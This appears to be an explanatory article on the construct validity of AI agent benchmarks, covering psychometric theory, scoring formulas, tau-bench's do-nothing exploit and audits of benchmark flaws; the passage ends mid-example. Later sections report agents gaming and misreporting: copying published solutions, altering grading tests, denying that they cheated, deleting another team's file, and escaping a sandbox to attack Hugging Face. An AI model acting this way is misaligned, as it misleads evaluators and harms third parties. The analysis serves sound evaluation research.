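# What agent benchmarks measure: the construct validity of capability tests for AI agents

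## What it means for a test of an agent to be valid

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands or opens web pages, then uses the result to choose its next action. Developers and researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A benchmark usually yields a single number, such as the percentage of tasks the agent completed. AI companies publish these numbers in their reports on new models. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act also names benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

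Almost everyone who reads a benchmark score takes it as a sign of something broader than the tasks themselves, such as skill at software engineering or the ability to work without supervision. This broader property is the construct, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support reading the score as a measure of it. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1950s, and AI researchers have recently adopted it because they face the same problem. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), regards benchmarks as fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway.

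### What goes into a score

The word "agent" covers more than the model. At least five parts can affect a score:

- the model, meaning the trained network itself
- the instructions it receives, including the wording of the task
- the harness (also called a scaffold), the software that runs the model step by step, manages its memory and connects it to tools
- the tools, such as a terminal, a browser or a search engine
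- the budget of steps, tokens, time or money

Changing any one of these can move the score while the other four stay the same. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "scaffold confounding" for this problem, in which the score mixes the model's ability with the engineering around it. A tester also can't assume that the largest budget shows an agent at its best. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, describes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues built from more than 21,000 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. In most of the runs they studied, more reasoning effort lowered accuracy.

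Performance and capability need separate words. Performance is what an agent did on particular tasks, with a particular model, instructions, harness, tools and budget. Capability is what it can do across a range of tasks, including many that nobody has set. The tester observes performance and infers capability from it. A genuine success shows that the agent can do the task at least sometimes, but a failure shows only that the agent did not manage it with that setup on that attempt.

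A battery is a collection of tasks, often from several benchmarks, whose results someone combines into one score. Batteries invite the broadest claims.

### Cronbach, Meehl and Messick

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Its main innovation was construct validity, which two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They argued that construct validity matters whenever no outside criterion or agreed universe of test content fully defines the quality being tested. Anxiety is one such quality, and general ability in an agent is another.

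Their worked example is a "test X" whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing that he has failed a psychology exam. That coefficient and a description of the sample are enough to predict sweaty palms. Saying that test X measures proneness to anxiety is a much bigger claim, because other explanations could fit the same correlation. Perhaps the test measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. The investigator therefore collects more evidence. Test X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aim, which counts against the ambition explanation. The case for the anxiety interpretation rests on this whole pattern, and on a theory of anxiety that predicts which measures the test should correlate with and which it should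 not.

Going from "this agent completed 70% of these tasks" to "this agent is good at software engineering" involves the same step up. A log file is enough to support the first claim, but to support the second, someone has to come up with rival explanations for the result and test them.

A test can also become better than the standard that first justified it. Cronbach and Meehl use the thermometer as an example. People first trusted it because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. They then found that it gave more regular results than touch, and eventually a theory of heat explained why. An agent benchmark could likewise be justified at first by its agreement with expert opinion and later be used to correct that opinion. But that would take regular results and a good theory, and agent testing is short of both.

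In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick gave construct validity its most influential modern form. He argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a test's scores, rather than of the test itself. The same benchmark can therefore support a narrow claim about an agent but not a broader one. This view has critics, including Borsboom and colleagues (2004, cited in Salaudeen et al.), but the main professional bodies for educational and psychological testing endorse it.

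Messick named two ways a test can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the construct. A "software engineering" benchmark made up entirely of bug fixes, for example, omits design, code review and talking to the people who want the software. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the test also measures something else. This may make the tasks harder, as when an agent that can do the work loses marks for formatting its answer wrongly. It may also make them easier. Messick's example is a reading passage that some pupils already know. The equivalent for an agent is contamination, where the test problems or their solutions were in the model's training data. Most real tests have both faults, and fixing one can worsen the other, because a more realistic task covers more of the construct but also adds ways to fail for irrelevant reasons.

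What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim. Messick observes that skill in communicating mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the broader construct of "mathematical power". Similarly, a clever harness distorts the score for a researcher who wants to know how good the model is, but a company deciding whether to buy the finished product wants the harness's effect included because it will be paying for the harness too.

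Salaudeen and colleagues propose a working rule that the further a claim reaches beyond the measurement, the more evidence it needs. If an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, we need little more evidence to conclude that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much more to conclude that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. An advantage of this rule is that flawed benchmarks can still be useful, since a test too narrow to support the broader conclusion may be good enough to support the more limited one.

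### Kinds of evidence

Content evidence concerns how well a test's tasks cover what it is meant to measure. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, examined nine coding benchmarks from the evaluation reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the newest leading models at the time of the study in October 2026. One benchmark had too little documentation to analyse. Only two of the other eight had an explicit statement of what they were meant to measure, so the researchers inferred the rest from the tasks. Seven of the eight report a pass rate, the share of solutions that meet the acceptance criteria. A high pass rate is decent evidence that an agent can implement a change that someone else has specified, but weak evidence that it can work out requirements, design an architecture, review code or maintain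 a system for years. Berndt and colleagues do not call any of the benchmarks invalid, since they did not audit how the makers had validated them. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) applies the same idea to work in general by mapping agent benchmarks onto taxonomies of human work and computing the percentage of the taxonomies' paths that the benchmarks reach.

Criterion evidence comes from comparing the score with an accepted outside standard. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, uses a second language model to play the customer, so the natural standard is how well the same agent does with real people. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study in which Seshadri and colleagues made this comparison on the benchmark's retail tasks, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents' success rates differed by up to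 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers also made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, which exaggerated the effect of difficulty.

Predictive evidence is criterion evidence in which the standard lies outside the test and is usually measured later. For agents, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) defines predictive validity as the correlation between agents' ranks on the test and their ranks outside it. A tester might rank ten industrial-maintenance agents on one set of tasks, rank them again on tasks held back when the test was built, and check how closely the two rankings agree. The paper proposes that benchmarks be compared on this correlation instead of on average scores, and it lists what remains untested.

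Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. Tests of agents often come with several graders: the benchmark's own automatic score, a language model acting as judge, and checks on the record of the agent's actions. Researchers tend to treat these as interchangeable measures of "success". *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tests this assumption on tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench, by applying the graders to the same episodes and comparing the results with human labels. The labels record separately whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the company's policy, and whether it was right to commit to the action it took. A grader can closely match the labels for one of these but not the other two, in which case "success" is not a single construct that all the graders measure.

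Discriminant evidence shows that a test's scores are not strongly related to measures that the construct implies they should be unrelated to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes this in a rubric for rating safety studies. To earn the top mark, an evaluation must, among other things, distinguish its target from neighbouring constructs, such as situational awareness from plain instruction-following. For example, an agent that remarks that it is in a test may have worked this out for itself or picked up a hint in its instructions.

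The largest check of convergence and discrimination so far did not include agents. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 single-turn benchmarks, in which the model answers once. They tested whether benchmarks for the same concept rank the models alike, and whether benchmarks for different concepts rank them differently. For capabilities, benchmarks for the same concept mostly ranked the models alike, but so did benchmarks for different concepts. Reasoning benchmarks, for example, agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another.

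When Desai and colleagues tried to predict how strongly any two benchmarks correlate, the scoring method mattered more than it should have. A shared score format (multiple choice, exact match or a model judge) was about twice as strong a predictor as a shared concept. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias, but when scored by accuracy, its ranking of models resembled the rankings from reasoning tests more than those from other bias tests. This is probably because a model can get BBQ's questions wrong through either prejudice or careless reading. For example, one question describes Maria and John going to the gym and asks who is strong, and the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to know.

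These results could arise because the benchmarks fail to separate reasoning from knowledge, or because models that are better at one really are better at the other, since both improve with general ability. The authors say their analysis does not rule out the second explanation. Either way, a company that reports a "reasoning" score next to a "knowledge" score may be giving nearly the same information twice.

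### What benchmark makers do in practice

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks, shows how often benchmark makers gather evidence of this kind. The review started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept 445. For each paper, they answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks and metrics it used, and what its makers claimed.

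Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some 12.3% drew their material only from data that happened to be at hand, and another 27.0% did so in part. Relying on such data can distort a test in ways that are hard to spot. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a model's score on its problems would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% presented any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

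The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was a middling 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Deciding whether a definition is "contested" also takes judgement. The review describes habits that agent testing inherited, but it stops at 2024 and covers only conference papers, so it misses the benchmarks that AI companies release on their own.

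For a test of an agent to be valid, the tester has to make sure that the agent can complete the task only if it has the capability being tested (task validity) and that the grader reports success only when the agent has completed the task (outcome validity). Both are fairly easy to arrange with a multiple-choice question, but not when the agent can act freely on a live website for an hour.

### General and restricted scores

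Behind almost every headline number is an average. Let *s(a, t)* be the chance that agent *a* succeeds at task *t*, and let *p(t)* be the weight of that task, with all the weights adding up to 1. A general score is then the agent's average success over the distribution of tasks:

$$G(a) = \sum_t p(t)\, s(a,t)$$

Everything contentious sits in *p*. Which tasks get any weight at all, and how much?

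The most ambitious answer gives some weight to everything. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and made it exact. An environment, in their framework, is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards: a game, a puzzle, a job. They took the set *E* of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The intelligence of an agent π is

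$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here *V* is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth.

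Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue earns a very high reward in chess and almost none in other environments, and chess has a small weight because it is fairly complex. Deep Blue ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward so far, because that program earns a little in a great many simple environments. This ranking follows from the weights, but whether it is right depends on what one wants the word "intelligence" to mean.

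Nobody can run this test, because *K* can be approximated but not computed. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Its weights are also not quite neutral, because *K* depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Changing the language shifts *K* by at most a constant, but a constant of 10 bits can change an environment's weight a thousandfold. The formula is still useful as a limiting case. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that it works as a measure when *E* is a smaller set, and every real battery restricts it in this way, with a finite list of tasks in place of *E* and somebody's choices in place of 2 to the power of −*K*. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues compared benchmarks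 of "general" ability to a children's book museum that claims to contain everything in the world, but has particular exhibits such as a Carrot Room and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors.

A restricted score narrows the average further, and on purpose. For a chosen subset *S* of the tasks it is

$$G_S(a) = \frac{\sum_{t \in S} p(t)\, s(a,t)}{\sum_{t \in S} p(t)}$$

An analyst can choose the subset by domain, such as web development or customer service, or by a property that tasks in different domains share, like how long a task takes a person or whether a program can check the result. Terminal-Bench, one of the coding benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues examined, records an estimate of how long each task takes an expert, so an analyst can select its tasks by completion time.

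Restriction by component behaviour changes what counts as success rather than which tasks are included. The tester scores one part of a larger task, such as finding the faulty file, and ignores whether the agent went on to repair it. Component scores are easy to misread. An agent that succeeds at each of five necessary steps 90% of the time will complete the whole task only 59% of the time if its failures are independent, though it may do better if it notices its mistakes and goes back to fix them.

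An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. A suite has 100 tasks of three kinds, and two agents attempt all of them.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 90% | 70% |
| Browsing | 30 | 50% | 70% |
| Open-ended | 10 | 10% | 50% |
| All tasks count equally | 100 | 70% | 68% |
| All three kinds count equally | 100 | 50% | 63% |

Agent A solves 54 of 60 coding tasks, 15 of 30 browsing tasks and 1 of 10 open-ended tasks, which is 70% of the suite. If the three kinds of task count equally, its score is the average of 90%, 50% and 10%, which is 50%. The first score is higher because the suite's builders wrote six times as many coding tasks as open-ended ones, perhaps because coding tasks are easier to grade. Agent B solves slightly fewer tasks overall than Agent A but scores much higher when the three kinds count equally.

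Equal weights are no more natural than the others, and they make the overall score more sensitive to luck in categories with few tasks. Agent A's 10% on open-ended work rests on ten tasks, so one more lucky success would raise its overall score by 1 point under the first weighting and by more than 3 under the second. The reversal also bears on the common advice to trust a benchmark's ranking of agents more than its absolute scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* supports this advice with tests on eight agent benchmarks, in which rankings held up better than scores when the researchers used only some of the tasks. That result is useful for saving money on testing, but it is less reassuring when the mix of tasks in the benchmark differs from the mix in the job.

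### The item response model

Averages have another weakness: two agents are comparable only if they attempted the same tasks, or equally hard ones. Psychometricians deal with this by giving every task a difficulty and every test-taker an ability, and letting the gap between them determine the chance of success. In the simplest item response model, with ability θ and difficulty *b*,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

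An agent with ability 2 that attempts a task of difficulty 1 has a gap of 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or a 73% chance of success. Its chance is 50% on a task of difficulty 2 and 12% on one of difficulty 4. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which agents solved which tasks. Only differences on the scale are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged.

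Researchers can test the model's assumption that one ability is enough. Desai and colleagues took pairs of benchmarks, hid a fifth of the results and predicted them twice, once with a single ability per AI model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly picked success had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly picked failure. For pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, separate abilities improved the AUC by only 0.011, less than the 0.016 gain for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. The gain was 0.062 when one benchmark tested refusing harmful requests and the other tested not refusing harmless ones, so a single ability per AI model clearly loses information for those pairs.

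The results of the two invented agents fail the same test. If all tasks of one kind are equally difficult, a success rate of 90% corresponds to a gap between ability and difficulty of 2.2, and a rate of 50% to a gap of zero. Agent A solves 90% of coding tasks and 50% of browsing tasks, which implies that browsing is 2.2 units harder than coding. Agent B solves 70% of each, which implies that they are equally hard. In this model a task's difficulty is the same for every agent, so no choice of abilities and difficulties can reproduce both agents' results. An analyst would have to add a second ability or report the two kinds of task separately.

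## τ-bench: passing without doing the task

Averages and item response models both use records of which tasks an agent passed. τ-bench, the customer-service test, can record a task as passed even when the agent does nothing.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. A language model plays the customer, following a script that gives the customer's identity, request and preferences. The agent cannot see this script. It gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database, and it may take up to 30 actions, each a message to the customer or a tool call. The tools block some policy violations, such as charging a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent has to avoid the others itself. For example, the airline's baggage allowance depends on cabin and membership tier, and the agent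 must work out how many bags to charge for.

The grader ignores how the conversation went. Yao and colleagues wrote each script so that the policy allows only one correct final state of the database, and a program checks whether the agent left the database in exactly that state. For some tasks the program also searches the agent's messages for required text. The score for an attempt is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

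where each factor is 0 or 1. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, and would settle for whichever saves more money if only one is possible. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else in the database, and mention the amounts 54.04 and 41.64, the savings from the two options. This kind of grading is fast, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation.

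### How doing nothing earns a pass

Some of the simulated customers ask for things that the policy forbids. These tasks test whether the agent knows when to refuse, and an agent can pass them as follows:

1. The customer asks for a refund on a ticket that turns out to be non-refundable.
2. A competent agent looks up the booking, checks the policy and refuses, which changes nothing in the database.
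3. The correct final state is therefore the original database, and the task requires no particular text in the agent's messages.
4. An agent that returns an empty response also leaves the database as it was.
5. The program finds the right database and no missing text, so both factors are 1 and the agent passes.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, report that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Yao and colleagues had tested twelve language models as agents, and the do-nothing agent beats all twelve on the airline tasks. Some of their results, all from 2024, stand beside it here:

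| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 35.2% | 61.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34.7% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.4% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.8% | 20.0% |

GPT-4o may have refused the forbidden requests for the right reasons, so its airline score was not necessarily 38 points too high. But the score doesn't show why GPT-4o passed the tasks that a do-nothing agent also passes, or even how many of them it passed. GPT-4o passed an average of 17.6 of the 50 airline tasks, and the do-nothing agent passes 19. GPT-4o's score on the other 31 tasks would be 0% if all of its successes were among those 19, and 57% if none were.

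Other evidence suggests that the airline score did provide some information about agents that attempted the tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its airline score fell by 22.4 points, to 10.8%. Without the rules on which requests to refuse, GPT-4o presumably granted many that it should have refused.

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of reliability, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* attempts. GPT-4o's score on retail tasks dropped from about 61% for one attempt to under 25% for eight. The do-nothing agent does the same thing every time, so its score stays at 38% for any *k*.

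### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues state task validity and outcome validity as "if and only if" conditions, so each can fail in two ways. Task validity fails when a shortcut lets an incapable agent succeed or a broken tool makes a capable agent fail. Outcome validity fails when the grader passes bad work or rejects good work because it takes an unexpected form.

Task validity and outcome validity are easy to confuse, and τ-bench's fault can be classed as a failure of either. If the task is to leave the database in the right state, the do-nothing agent completes it without having the capability being tested, so task validity fails. Outcome validity fails instead if the task is to deal with the customer properly, because the grader passes an agent that hasn't done so. Zhu and colleagues use τ-bench as their example of poor task validity in the main text, but list the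 fault under outcome validity in their detailed assessment.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examines a clearer case of the second kind in MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark in which agents work with simulated patient records. When an agent sends a change to a record, the software replies that the change succeeded, but no code carries it out. The grader scores the agent's message instead of the record. The benchmark's makers chose and documented this simplification, but an agent that relies on the reply cannot tell that the record is unchanged.

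### The audit of ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned their two criteria into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 yes-or-no items on task validity, outcome validity and reporting. They collected 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won conference awards, and applied the checklist to ten that were open source. Seven of the ten violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

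These counts mix serious faults with small ones, because a single failed item was enough. MLE-bench, a test of machine learning engineering, is among the seven with task-validity problems only because its instructions don't specify the versions of tools such as Python. The sizes of the errors are more informative:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | Agents can alter the tests that grade them | An agent could score 100% without doing any task |
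| τ-bench (airline) | Some tasks need no action or required text | An agent scores 38% by doing nothing |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary too little | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome browser tasks) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for a leading open-source agent |
| WebArena (use of websites) | Loose text matching and an unreliable AI judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

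The SWE-Lancer and τ-bench figures are what an agent could get by exploiting each benchmark's fault, and they don't show that any agent on a leaderboard did so. The KernelBench figure comes from retesting code that an AI system had already written, so that error affected real results. Zhu and colleagues also cite evidence that faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes, changed agents' leaderboard rankings.

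Gaps in reporting help explain how such faults survive. Only one of the ten benchmarks, GAIA, came with a score for a trivial agent, which is the easiest way to discover that an agent can score points by doing nothing. Only MLE-bench came with measures of statistical significance. More recent reporting looks little better. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, against 0.66 for four on older, static benchmarks, though a single auditor did all the scoring. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, December 2026) still found frequent flaws of these kinds in widely used agent benchmarks.

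### Later versions of τ-bench

τ²-bench, released in 2025, has three domains where τ-bench had two. According to a comparison in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), it also has 38 tools instead of 28, and its longest conversations run to about 80 turns instead of 50. The built-in grading still compares the final state with a correct one, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* describes it. On that comparison alone, a reasoned refusal and an empty reply look the same.

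A language model that reads the conversation could in principle tell them apart, but *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* gives reason for caution. Over 2,160 episodes of τ²-bench, a model judge agreed with the built-in grading only 56.2% of the time, although it repeated its own verdicts 98.2% of the time. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11 episodes in which the agent made a database change it should not have made. A simple rule, which compared whether a change was expected with whether one occurred, caught all 11.

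The final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. Yao and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that an agent can break the policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27% to 78% of reported successes reached the right end state but violated the procedure.

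Repairing a benchmark also changes what its old scores mean. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited the public leaderboards of τ²-bench and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and found that a correct, openly announced fix to a grader changed the order of the agents. Liu also traced a 13-point gap between two agents on airline tasks to the grader. One agent often ended conversations without triggering grading, so the software recorded about half of its episodes as failures without scoring them. When Liu graded those episodes by the benchmark's own rule, the gap closed.

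### Auditing what agents did

A flaw in a benchmark distorts a score only if it affected the run that produced that score. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (July 2026), Shao, Chen and colleagues checked for this in the records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks, none of them τ-bench. They use "protocol" to mean everything between the task and the score, including what the agent can see, what it can change, and how the grader works. A protocol is valid if success still requires the intended capability.

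The audit procedure, HackDetect, first reconstructs what the agent was supposed to do and which information should have stayed hidden. It then picks out events in the run that might matter, such as the agent opening a private file. A language model examines each event to determine whether the protocol exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the resulting work received credit. Finally, HackDetect checks the model's answers against the original records. Crediting an invalid submission counts as a case even if the agent attempted no trick, but opening a hidden file without using it does not.

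Frontier Science, a set of research questions, had the highest rate. In 331 of 494 successful runs (67%), the score did not reflect the intended capability, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. AutoLab, where agents do research and optimisation tasks, had 24 cases in 36 runs. No other benchmark had a rate above 22%, and five sets of runs had no cases. Frontier Science accounted for about three quarters of the 431 cases, so the audit does not show that most agent scores are wrong. For five benchmarks, the researchers had selected runs that already looked suspicious, so those rates can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole benchmark.

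On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, HackDetect found 29 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine ones. The true rate of copying may therefore be somewhat higher than the audit found.

To measure the damage, Shao and colleagues subtract the score an agent gets without the shortcut from the score it gets with it:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

Only five cases allowed a usable comparison, and in those the gap, *G*, ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others 0.403. The gap of 1.00 came from WildClawBench, a 2026 benchmark that gave full credit to an empty submission, much as τ-bench had done two years earlier. These results show that the error can account for most or all of a score, though five cases are too few to establish how large it usually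 is.

### Why rankings can shift

An error that raised every agent's score equally would not change the ranking. The error on Frontier Science may have been of this kind, since the share of misleading successes was 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi K2.6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Differences between models have been much larger on other tests.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results:

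| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar rates is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for this uncertainty to explain. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using. The rates therefore can't be subtracted from a model's score on another benchmark.

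*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating raises scores, using 22 models and 23 tasks from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but only 26.1% without cheating, and cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. Because cheating raises some models' scores more than others, it can reverse a ranking. For example, an agent that solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and passes 2 more by cheating would score 52, while an agent that solves only 40 honestly but passes 20 more by cheating would score 60.

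A tester also can't measure a model's cheating rate once and keep correcting for it, because the rate can change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. When there were no earlier submissions to see, 33% of agents cheated, but 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) covers 3,810 passing runs and finds that the share of unearned passes often rises in newer models, though not steadily. A benchmark that was sound at release may therefore need another audit when a stronger agent arrives.

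Telling agents not to cheat only partly works. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the instructions made four models cheat more. Checking the records is still necessary because agents may not admit to cheating when asked afterwards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

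### Whether a shortcut is a capability

Finding a shortcut can take skill, sometimes more than the task itself. One could therefore argue that the score is not inflated and that the agent has shown a different capability from the one the testers had in mind. Whether this argument holds depends on the construct the benchmark is meant to measure.

A shortcut is legitimate when the construct includes it. Someone who wants the answer to a scientific question is usually glad if an agent finds it in a published paper. If Frontier Science tested how well agents answer questions using a search engine, many of the copied solutions would be genuine successes. They are misleading only when readers take the score to measure how well agents work out answers independently.

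The reply is also persuasive for hacking ability. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. This is strong evidence that they could break into computer systems, whatever effect it had on the validity of their scores. But some of the cheating models in Kouremetis's study had only searched the internet for published solutions, which provides little evidence about whether they could attack a system that nobody has written about.

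For most kinds of work the reply fails, because the shortcut exists only in the test. An agent that has learned to alter its tests can't use that skill to repair a company's software, and one that copies a known derivation may be unable to solve a new problem. A tester can check this by removing the shortcut and running the agent again. A score that stays about the same shows that the agent had the capability anyway, while a sharp drop shows that the original score depended on the shortcut and is of little use to a future user. The reply also fails when following rules is part of the construct, as in τ-bench, where an agent that gets the right result by breaking the company's policy has failed at part of what the test is meant to measure.

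The reply doesn't apply to the do-nothing agent, which never looked for a shortcut. It passes 19 airline tasks without reading the policy or looking up a booking, and it would fail every customer who was entitled to a change.

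## SWE-bench Verified: passing tests and doing software work

In SWE-bench Verified, agents have to repair real software. An agent that does nothing scores zero, because every item has at least one test that fails until someone changes the code. After the benchmark's release in August 2024, AI companies routinely quoted their scores when they launched new models. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting its own scores and advised other companies to do the same.

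### From a bug report to a score

The items come from GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. Each project keeps its code in a repository. Anyone can report a bug or ask for a feature by opening an issue, and a programmer who wants to resolve it submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code. Good pull requests include unit tests, short programs that check whether part of the software works as it should. The project's maintainers review the change and, if they approve, merge it into the project.

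To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 items. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of them.

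Many of these items were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, an agent had to make the function issue a warning in the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't see. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the items, with three developers for each. It discarded an item if any of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them. It drew the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the old set to 33.2% on the new one. The new set was somewhat easier, but scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible items.

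One item that passed the screening concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. An agent's attempt at it goes as follows:

1. The agent receives the repository as it stood before the fix, along with the text of the issue. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes when given the expression (2\*x)/(x-1), because the code uses a variable before giving it a value.
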